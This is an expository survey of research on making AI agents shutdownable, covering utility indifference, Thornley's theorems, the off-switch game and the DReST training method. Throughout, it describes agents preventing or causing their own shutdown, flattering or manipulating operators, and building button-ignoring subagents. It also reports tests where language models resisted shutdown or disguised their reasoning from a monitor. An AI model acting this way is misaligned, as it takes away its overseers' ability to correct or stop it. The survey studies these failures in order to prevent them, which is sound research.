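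In the concert example, the stand-ins are a person checking the visitor's ID and finding it valid, and a person checking and finding no valid ID. The robot gains by serving a drink in the first case and loses by serving one in the second. Nothing else at the bar affects its reward. The robot can't influence who gets checked and usually doesn't know who was, so it has to treat every visitor as if they might have been checked.

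For a shutdown button, designers could use a random device that occasionally presses the button and occasionally blocks it. An agent rewarded only when the device acts couldn't gain by manipulating people. It would still have to shut down after any press, because the press might have come from the device. But if the agent learned that the device had not acted, nothing it did would affect its reward, and the method would fail.

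Effective disbelief makes an agent act as if some unriggable event could never happen. The designers give the agent a constant reward whenever the event occurs, so only the cases where it doesn't occur affect the agent's choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to a bet on a coin. A person who will receive a fixed sum on heads, whatever they bet, is as willing to bet on tails as someone certain of tails. If the robot gets a constant reward for every visitor the person at the door doesn't check, it behaves as if the person checked everyone and stops handing out extra wristbands.

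The event has to be unriggable, or the agent will try to bring it about whenever the constant is better than what it could otherwise get. This also helps explain the coin and the arm. By Theorem 5, the compensated agent acts as if a press were impossible, but it can rig the press, so it can choose which outcomes to disregard.

### When avoiding the button costs nothing

Compensation keeps an agent from accepting a worse result on its task to avoid having its shutdown button pressed, but the agent may still avoid a press by taking a route that is better for its task anyway. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studied this in systems that try to learn what a person values. Carey supposed that the programmers had a 10% chance of making an error that led the system to seek harmful outcomes, and added a shutdown button as a safeguard. The system always obeyed the button in one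 particular state, but it could take a path that avoided that state.

Carey used a simple form of compensation, in which a system that is shut down receives the reward it would otherwise have expected from that state onwards. When the path around the button gave slightly less reward than the ordinary route, the system took the ordinary route and people could shut it down, which gave them an expected result of 0.9. When the path gave slightly more reward, the faulty system took it. In one case in twenty this led to a loss of 50, which lowered the average by 2.5, more than all the other cases could add. Carey thinks this extra reward is realistic, because a system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

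Carey also considered compensating the system so precisely that it was always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative. But its choice would then often be undefined. Telling it to break ties by deferring to people would make it defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and it would lose most of its autonomy.

In Holtman's simulations, the agent's choice also depended on whether pressing or disabling its button lowered production. The factory agent could press the button, disable it, or leave it alone, and Holtman varied how many cars it made while pressing or disabling it. When production fell by 1% or 2%, the agent left the button alone. When production rose by 1% or 2%, it was indifferent between pressing and disabling the button, and did one or the other. When production didn't change, it was indifferent among all three options. Holtman's condition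 is therefore that pressing or disabling the button must leave the agent worse off.

Any loss from tampering, however small, is enough to deter an indifferent agent, whereas an agent with a fixed shutdown value may tamper even at a considerable loss. Holtman suggests a design in which an operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the absence of a message counts as pressing the shutdown button. The agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key to disable this button. Designers could also penalize the agent if any object entered a safety zone around its computer, though it might find a loophole in the definition of the zone.

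A later method, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), tries to make other forms of tampering pointless. It lets the agent refuse any shutdown request or other change to its goal without effort, so the agent has no reason to work at preventing requests. The reward for an action is the agent's prediction of how much that action would advance its original goal if it refused every request, plus a small bonus for accepting requests. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, and later rewards don't affect its choice.

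Suppose an agent could earn 10 by walking straight to its target and refusing to shut down on the way, or 9 by first detouring to disable the shutdown signal. If it gets a bonus of 0.1 for being willing to accept shutdown requests, it can earn 10.1 by walking straight there and accepting them, so it does that. It gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. Building the arm for the coin wouldn't help it either, because the prediction assumes that it would refuse to shut down after a press.

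Hudson found that the method worked in simple grid worlds. A version given to language models as written instructions greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could still disrupt requests if it lost nothing by doing so, so disrupting the channel for sending them must leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

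### Obeying an operator who has been misled

According to Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), utility indifference gives an agent no reason to preserve equipment used only for shutdown, to avoid building agents that ignore shutdown requests, or to make sure that people have the information they need to give the right instruction. The first two gaps follow from Theorem 6. Because of the third, an agent can obey every request it receives and still not be under human control.

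Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose it learns that flattery makes conversations longer, and that flattered users are less likely to end a conversation that is bad for them. A compensated chatbot has no reason to flatter people to prevent a shutdown request. It still flatters them because that makes conversations longer, and as a side effect they are less likely to request a shutdown.

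Carey and Everitt give a formal version in which manipulating the operator slightly increases the agent's task reward. The operator requests shutdown exactly when it is needed, unless the agent has manipulated them, in which case they sometimes fail to request it. The agent chooses to manipulate the operator and then obeys the operator's instructions. The operator's average outcome is −1/4, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

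They prove that utility indifference leads to obedience and benefits the user under four conditions:

1. Pursuing the task as if no shutdown request could arrive leaves the person vigilant, meaning that they still request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse.
2. Pursuing the task in this way never removes the agent's ability to shut down, along with any agents it has built.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
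4. Shutting down never does harm in itself.

The first condition excludes the flattering chatbot by assumption, and the second excludes the machines that ignore the button. The proof is therefore more useful as a list of conditions that designers must meet by other means than as a reason to trust the method.

An improved version, causal indifference, makes the second condition much weaker. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, and Taylor described it in 2016. The agent maximizes

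E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)] + E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(press)],

where "do" means that the agent imagines someone reaching in and setting the button by hand, with everything else left as it was. An unpressed button then reveals nothing about the coin. The task is worth 5 with or without the arm, so even a tiny cost is enough to stop the agent from building it. Shutdown also counts in full. For the building machinery, safe software scores 9.99 + 0 and software that ignores the button scores 10 − 1,000,000, so the agent writes the safe version.

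Causal indifference therefore solves both problems that Soares and colleagues found, but Arbital raises the concern that it ignores why people press the button. A press is often a sign of something else, such as a fire in the building. An agent that imagines the button being set independently of such causes may plan for circumstances very unlike those in which people would actually press it.

Compensation also fails in the manipulated-operator example. Manipulation increases the agent's task reward even if the operator's instruction is held fixed, so the agent still manipulates. Carey and Everitt propose choosing the best policy only from those that obey requests, keep the person vigilant and can be stopped without harm. To apply this directly, designers would need to know the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew it could have the agent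 maximize it instead. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and tools that detect lies inside a model. But their guarantee requires certainty that the person is vigilant, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

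## Why exact indifference is easily lost

A compensating term keeps an agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting the value of shutdown whenever the agent's prospects change. Without that adjustment, an agent that happens to be indifferent will probably develop a preference when its prospects change. Thornley's three theorems cover many agents that don't maximize expected utility, so designers can't avoid the problem just by abandoning that model. To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, they have to be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions.

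### Leave, Prevent and Cause

The First Theorem concerns an agent with three options. It can leave its shutdown button alone (Leave), try to stop people from pressing it (Prevent), or try to get it pressed (Cause). The options differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. If nobody presses it, the agent's prospects are the same whichever option it chose. If someone does, the agent shuts down at once.

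The theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each option by what it expects to follow.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else turns out the same.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other.
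5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a higher chance of that outcome.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the unpressed outcome and Cause if it prefers the pressed outcome.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the agent would rather stay on, and thinks the chance of a press is 30% under Leave, 10% under Prevent and 90% under Cause. It therefore expects a 70% chance of staying on under Leave, 90% under Prevent and 10% under Cause. Because it doesn't care about the manipulation itself, it values staying on the same whichever option it chose, and the same goes for shutting down. The options therefore differ only in their percentages, and the agent chooses Prevent because it gives the highest chance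 of staying on. An agent that would rather shut down chooses Cause, which gives a 90% chance of that.

The proof does not depend on how strong the preference is, so an agent that only barely prefers to stay on will choose Prevent as reliably as one that strongly prefers to stay on.

### One extra unit

Suppose now that the agent does maximize expected utility, that the chances of a press are the same as before, and that both outcomes are worth 100. All three options are then worth 100, and the agent has no reason to touch the button. Improving either outcome by a single unit changes this:

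| Value if unpressed | Value if pressed | Prevent | Leave | Cause | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | has no preference |
| 101 | 100 | 100.9 | 100.7 | 100.1 | prevents |
| 100 | 101 | 100.1 | 100.3 | 100.9 | causes |

In the middle row, the agent interferes with people's control over the button for an expected gain of 0.2, because interfering involves no loss. As in the 2015 model, a large enough loss would deter it, but that loss has to be larger if the agent's preference is stronger.

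The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom be in the top row. Of the earlier conditions, it keeps only transitivity and independence from other options, and it adds one called completeness. For any two prospects, a complete agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent has no preference between two prospects and a small improvement to either prospect doesn't create one. The theorem states that if an agent that meets these three conditions lacks a preference between X and Y, it ranks anything better than X above Y and anything worse than X below Y.

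Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. Its run may be short or long, and in either case it may find from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. It must then prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

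The share of pairs in which the agent lacks a preference shrinks as the agent makes finer distinctions. With anything from 0 to 99 facts, there are 10,000 pairs, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 100 of them. But fewer than 99% of its real choices may involve a preference about shutdown, because designers might arrange for it to face mostly matched pairs, which is the purpose of a compensating term.

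*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a conflict between two things people want from an agent. While it is running, they want it to use resources to get from a result A1 to a better result A2, but not to use any to move between either result and a shutdown, B. If the agent were indifferent between A1 and B, and between A2 and B, it would also be indifferent between A1 and A2, and would do no work to improve its results.

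### What a patient agent will give up

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its task. The Third Theorem suggests that this won't reliably prevent interference, because an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept worse results now to control whether it shuts down later.

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of its other options. It also assumes that the agent cares only about when the button is pressed and how well it does at each step, and that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Thornley argues that a useful fact-finder should prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If it is also indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and running through tomorrow without finding anything, it will give up all of today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and find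 101 facts tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

Exact indifference doesn't help here either. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two runs. In one, it finds 50 facts today and 60 tomorrow. In the other, it finds 50 today and then shuts down. Suppose too that it will always trade 10 facts today for 15 tomorrow:

- It prefers 40 today and 75 tomorrow to 50 and 60, and so also to 50 and a shutdown. It will give up 10 facts today to prevent the shutdown if it can then find 75 tomorrow.
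- It prefers 50 and 60 to 60 today and 45 tomorrow. It therefore also prefers 50 and a shutdown to 60 and 45, and will give up 10 facts today to bring about a shutdown that spares it the poorer tomorrow.

The same agent will therefore make sacrifices to prevent shutdown in one situation and to cause it in another. The theorem doesn't establish that an opportunity to interfere will arise, or that the sacrifice required will be small enough for the agent to accept. Designers could in principle keep an agent safe by making interference require a larger sacrifice than the agent would ever accept, but they would have to know how much it would accept, and that amount increases with the patience that makes the agent useful.

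### Which condition could designers drop?

Thornley suggests checking each condition in turn. Could designers train a useful agent to violate it, and would the violation keep the agent from manipulating the button? A brief review found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes:

| What designers might give up | What it would cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking a step ahead | The agent would be of little use |
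| Preferring better chances | The agent couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity, or indifference to shifted probabilities | Perhaps little usefulness, but with no obvious gain in safety |
| Independence from other options | The failures of compensating terms |
| Fine distinctions between results | The agent would often settle for worse results |
| Patience | The agent would neglect long projects |
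| Indifference to manipulating the button | Designers would need an aversion that is both general and strong |

Compensating terms violate independence because they make the value of shutdown depend on what else the agent could do. If the best available task is worth 1, the agent values shutdown at 1 and is indifferent between the two. If a task worth 2 becomes available, the agent values shutdown at 2 and so prefers shutdown to the task worth 1.

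The most natural remedy is to teach the agent to dislike manipulation, but it may learn to avoid only the specific methods it is trained against. Designers could put it in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button, and give it a lower reward whenever it does. After enough training, it would reliably let the person through, but it could still mislead people about its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. Designers could train against each of these methods too, and the agent might learn a separate aversion to each without any aversion to manipulation in general.

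The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose the agent treats preventing a press as a loss of 5, and preventing one lowers the chance of shutdown by 20 percentage points. If staying on is worth 10 more than shutting down, prevention gains the agent 2 on average, which is less than 5, so it leaves the button alone. If a new opportunity makes staying on worth 100 more, prevention gains it 20, and the aversion no longer stops it. An agent could therefore pass every test in training and still prevent a press after its release.

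The table leaves out completeness. Giving it up would allow preferential gaps, and Thornley later built a proposal on them.

### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out the ordinary way that requests change preferences. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the revolting things it picks up on walks, but when Thorstad asks it to drop one, it prefers to drop it and does. Thorstad argues that Thornley's agents act on the preferences they have without a request, whereas people who want to avert a catastrophe would ask the agent to stop.

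Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request can matter in two ways.

A request can change what the agent believes. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 if all goes well, shutdown is worth 7, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe from staying on at 0.1%, staying on is worth about 9, and the agent prefers it. If a request raises that estimate to 1%, staying on is worth −0.1, and the agent prefers to shut down. The theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will cause the button to be pressed. An agent that did not care about what people regard as a catastrophe would still prefer to stay on, however worried they sounded.

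An agent that respects human wishes can also care about a request for its own sake. Such an agent violates the third condition, so the proof no longer applies to it.

Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to manipulation apply here too, but Thorstad thinks they assume too much, because designers would need to teach that specific aversion only if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop. This is a much stronger assumption than that the agent will sometimes fail to do what people want. Thorstad illustrates the difference with a pet dog that is often disobedient but won't eat its owner.

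Benavoli and colleagues also make the agent's preference depend on what people say. They derive results like Thornley's from the assumption that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task, but they reject that assumption because someone who says "shut down" prefers shutdown and someone who says "don't shut down" prefers the opposite. They then give the instruction lexical priority over the task, so that no improvement in the task, however large, can outweigh obedience, just as the second letter of a word affects alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same.

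That would deal with an aversion that is too weak, but Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would find such preferences hard to learn from examples of human choices. Absolute priority could also make an agent useless, because if it can always make its obedience slightly more certain, it will keep doing that instead of working.

An agent that always obeys requests might still discourage people from making them, as the flattering chatbot does. If the agent values the information it would get from a request, it has a reason to leave people free to make one.

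### Being switched off as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot of this kind. Its only goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

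Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for the person's decision. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. The robot accepts being switched off because the person's refusal is evidence that the action would have been a mistake. A disabling lightning strike would not be evidence of a mistake, so the robot would have reason to protect itself from lightning. It also has no reason to switch itself off before the person has decided.

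This deference is more robust than indifference. If the hotel becomes worth one more unit to Alice in every case, booking without asking is worth 11 and asking is worth about 18.6, so Rob still asks. A similar improvement was enough to make the indifferent agent interfere with its button.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty, but designers can't add unlimited uncertainty, because a robot with very little idea of what people want will often propose the wrong action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the off-switch, get that information, and then decide for itself.

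### Why the robot might not ask

Neth's main objection is that Alice's answer may not reflect what she wants. Rob could mishear her, or she could be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose Rob is fairly confident about the hotel and thinks it could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always right. Neth calculates that if more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong, Rob does better to book without asking. The same calculation for other beliefs gives:

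| What Rob thinks the hotel is worth | Book without asking | Ask, if answers are always right | Share of wrong answers at which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −2 to 98 | 48 | 48.02 | 0.04% |

A very confident robot will bypass a person who makes one mistake in 2,000, which is sensible if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery and shouldn't give the child an off-switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli and others, who found that a robot with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying.

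People most need an off-switch when the robot is confident and wrong. Neth imagines a robot that plans to stop climate change by a method that would permanently turn the sky orange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to describe human preferences exactly, since the robot would ask. If people can give misleading answers, designers have to get the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which may be just as hard.

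Rob could listen to Alice and then make its own decision. Under Neth's other assumptions, it can't expect to lose by doing this, but it wouldn't necessarily defer to her. If 2% of her answers are wrong, a Rob with the middle row's beliefs would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth also doubts that AI agents will always value free information. The proof that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might be misleading. Perfect updating is too hard to compute in general, so a sophisticated agent should allow for mistakes in its own updating.

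*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows, and finds that even when the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less, though it never makes their expected result worse.

Benavoli and colleagues identify another source of misleading answers in how companies train language models. People have to pick one of two responses, even if they find the two impossible to compare. They may choose differently on another day, which looks like irrationality to a system learning from their choices and weakens its reason to defer.

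### Premises still in dispute

Thornley and Thorstad disagree partly because they ask different questions. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will shut down whenever people want it to. Thorstad asks whether it would resist an urgent, well-explained request to prevent a catastrophe. Both could be right about the same agent, since it could heed the urgent request and still avoid a routine shutdown that nobody had explained.

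They disagree about how much respect for human wishes ordinary training will instil. Evidence from current language models partly supports Thorstad, since clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in the shutdown tests on maths problems. But Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in those tests were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. This makes it harder to conclude that the models have a settled respect for the people in charge.

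It is also unclear how often interference will require as little sacrifice as the First Theorem assumes. This is an empirical question that can't be answered from the theorems.

Neth points out that proofs of safety need strong assumptions about how an agent reasons to guarantee anything interesting, and real agents may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more agents but guarantee little. Thornley's theorems face a milder version of this problem. A trained system may well violate one of their conditions, perhaps by having inconsistent preferences. The theorems would then not apply to it, but it could still disable its shutdown button.

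## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's second and third theorems assume that an agent's preferences are complete, which rules out preferential gaps. People's preferences often do have such gaps.

Someone with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. A shopper who is indifferent between two shops selling the same milk at the same price will go to whichever one takes a penny off. With a preferential gap, a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes someone who sometimes picks pistachio ice cream over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio. If the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, this person still picks sometimes one and sometimes the other, even though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

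No utility function can represent these choices. If pistachio had the same utility as both plain mint and mint with chips, the two kinds of mint would have the same utility. Thornley therefore defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

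Thornley proposes training agents to have a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths. A run, or trajectory, is everything that happens from an agent's start to its shutdown. The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Suppose an agent's job is to put money in a user's account. Under POST, it prefers a one-day run that earns $3 to a one-day run that earns $2, and it ranks two-day runs the same way. But it has no preference between a one-day run that earns $3 and a two-day run that earns $1 million.

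Under POST, no improvement to a run of one length, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a run of another length. The gap between ice creams is much narrower, because Thornley would always choose the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint.

POST doesn't require the agent to have good goals. An agent that cares only about paperclips can satisfy it by preferring more paperclips among runs of the same length. Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it dislike resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them.

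If an agent chooses at random between short and long runs, it might seem that it would also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that it wouldn't:

1. The agent has no preference between runs of different lengths.
2. Outside training, every action leaves some chance of every possible length, so the agent never gets to choose a length outright.
3. A competent agent that has no preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely.
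4. The agent therefore won't pay to make a longer or shorter run more likely.
5. Interfering with shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals.
6. The agent will therefore almost never interfere with shutdown.

The second premise holds because an agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never learn that it was wrong, and would accept any bet against that length, however bad the terms. To support the third premise, Thornley imagines a shop that gives away an ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. The seller will secretly bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours will keep the dollar. The argument also needs some technical conditions, such as the agent having no circular preferences, to extend from single runs to gambles over runs.

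Thornley calls an agent that satisfies step 4 neutral. Neutrality alone leaves many choices open, so Thornley adds further conditions that lead to a complete rule. If *X<sub>l</sub>* is what option *X* offers when the run has length *l*, the agent chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

Σ *u<sub>l</sub>*(*X<sub>l</sub>*) > Σ *u<sub>l</sub>*(*Y<sub>l</sub>*),

where the sums run over all possible lengths. An agent that maximizes expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length, which depends on what the agent does. Here those probabilities are missing. Designers can make some lengths count for more by changing the scale of the utilities, but the agent's actions can't change these weights.

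Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. This person would still make long-term plans. For example, suppose an agent that may run for one day or two is offered $1 today or $3 tomorrow. Taking the $1 yields $1 in either case, and waiting yields nothing if it runs for one day and $3 if it runs for two. The agent adds up the amounts for each option, compares $2 with $3, and waits. In contrast, the compensated agents described earlier plan as if nobody will ever shut them down.

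### Two cheap ways to interfere

Suppose an agent's run is equally likely to be short or long, and the agent can change those odds by giving up 0.1 units of value. In the first case below, a long run is worth more than a short one, and the agent can nearly rule out an early shutdown. In the second, a long run goes badly, and the agent can make an early shutdown nearly certain. The last column adds the value of the short run to the value of the long run, as a neutral agent would.

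| Option | Value of short run | Value of long run | Chance of short run | Expected value | Neutral agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave alone | 10 | 30 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Case 1: prevent shutdown | 9.9 | 29.9 | 1% | 29.7 | 39.8 |
| Case 2: leave alone | 10 | −20 | 50% | −5 | −10 |
| Case 2: cause shutdown | 9.9 | −20.1 | 99% | 9.6 | −10.2 |

An agent that maximizes expected value interferes in both cases, while a neutral agent interferes in neither because interfering leaves it slightly worse off for each length of run. Making every short run in the second case worth a million more wouldn't change this. Unlike the agent in the 2015 model, a neutral agent ignores how the value of a short run compares with that of a long one.

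*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) rejects the simpler plan of training agents to prefer short runs, because such agents might misbehave to get themselves shut down.

If the agent in the table could interfere without giving anything up, its two totals would be equal and it might interfere at random. If interfering helped with its task, it would interfere every time. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

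A harder case arises when the agent can learn something from how long it runs. Suppose the agent can make 1 paperclip today if it allows shutdown, but none if it spends its effort on resisting. If it allows shutdown and people leave it on, it expects to make 2 more tomorrow. If it resists and survives, it will have learned that it is powerful enough to make 10 tomorrow. Adding the output of the short run to that of the long run gives 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown and 0 + 10 = 10 for resisting, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt, which would probably fail.

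News can also give a neutral agent a reason to interfere, as it did for the compensated agent in the example with the coin and the arm. In Thornley's version, an agent earns $2 over its first two days. If a coin then lands heads, the agent will run for a third day and earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent could earn $3 on the third day, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Before the coin lands, the agent can build a robot that will cut this chance to 20%.

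The robot does not change the value of a two-day run, but it raises the average value of a three-day run from $2.50 to $3.33. This is because four in nine three-day runs follow tails with the robot, compared with only one in six without it. The agent will therefore build the robot if it is free.

Thornley points out that building a robot uses up resources, and that the agent won't pay extra to hide the robot from people who would shut it down. Both points help, but a tiny loss is no longer enough to deter the agent. If it gives the two possible run lengths equal weight, it will build the robot at any price below about 42 cents.

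Thornley also expects that an agent that can easily commit itself would arrange to shut down immediately unless it got the best news, and regards this as fairly benign. This behavior might be safe, but an agent that shut down after most kinds of news would do little work, and it would again be causing its own shutdown.

### Rewarding a varied choice of lengths

Ordinary training teaches an agent to find the best action and repeat it. Thornley and colleagues needed a reward that would instead teach it to choose at random how long to run, while still doing well at each length. They called their method Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

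The agent plays a series of runs in the same environment. Its reward for each run is lower if it has already chosen that length often in the series. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. The reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current run in the series, *a* is how many earlier runs had the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

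A gridworld is a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one small example, the simulation shuts the agent down after two steps by default, which is long enough to reach a coin worth 2. If the agent steps on a button, it gets one more step and can reach a coin worth 4. Dividing each coin's value by *m* makes the two equally rewarding, because each is the best available for that length of run.

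Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has pressed the button in each of its first ten runs. Pressing it again would multiply the reward by 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59, while leaving it alone would multiply the reward by 0.9<sup>−5</sup>, or 1.69. Even in a series of only two runs, an agent that always presses the button gets 1.949 in total, while one that presses it half the time gets 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, an agent that earns the highest possible expected reward gets the best possible scores on two measures:

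Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log<sub>2</sub> P(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × E[*C* | *l*] / max E[*C* | *l*]

P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*, and *C* is the value of the coins it collects. Neutrality as a score measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths, which is different from refusing to pay for a change in the odds. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the small gridworld, four policies would score as follows:

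| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the button, takes the best coin | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Presses it 90% of the time, takes the best coin | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Presses it half the time, takes the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Presses it half the time, misses the coin in long runs | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

### From single gridworlds to language models

In their original study, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in nine gridworlds. In the main one, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button, and the coins were worth 1, 2 and 3. Agents played 2,048 series of 64 runs each. They learned to choose the run's length at random and to collect the most valuable coins available for each length. This took only slightly more runs than agents with an ordinary reward needed to learn to collect coins effectively. But each agent was trained for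 one gridworld, so the study couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to another.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, making sure that no test layout was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training layout. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with a reward equal to the value of the coins:

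| Agent | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time in every gridworld would score a Neutrality of 0.75. That is far from an even split, but Cullen and colleagues argue that any substantial randomness is enough for the theory. The DReST agents also collected more of the available coins in new gridworlds, which the researchers hadn't expected. Their explanation is that choosing at random keeps an agent from memorizing the training layouts.

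More varied training raised Neutrality in new gridworlds. When Cullen and colleagues trained PPO agents on only the 34 original layouts, without the rotated, reflected and shifted copies, Neutrality was 0.524 after 20 million steps. With the full set it was 0.805.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. When trained with the ordinary reward, it chose the long run every time.

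The researchers next tested whether the model would try to influence the person deciding when to shut it down. In one prompt, leaving the person alone gave a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the person changed the chances to 25% and 75%, but reduced the coins to 8 for an early shutdown and 30 for a late one. Influence therefore raised the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, even though the model would get fewer coins at either length. The model chose influence in 91% of such prompts after ordinary training and 47% after DReST. A neutral agent would never have chosen it, and a model that had only learned to answer at random would have chosen it about 47% of the time.

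A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has stronger evidence. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. They then tested them on 500 prompts about other kinds of tasks, in which the model could postpone its shutdown by accepting lower-quality work:

| Model | Average probability of postponing shutdown | Prompts where postponing was the likelier choice |
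|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 22.7% | 0% |

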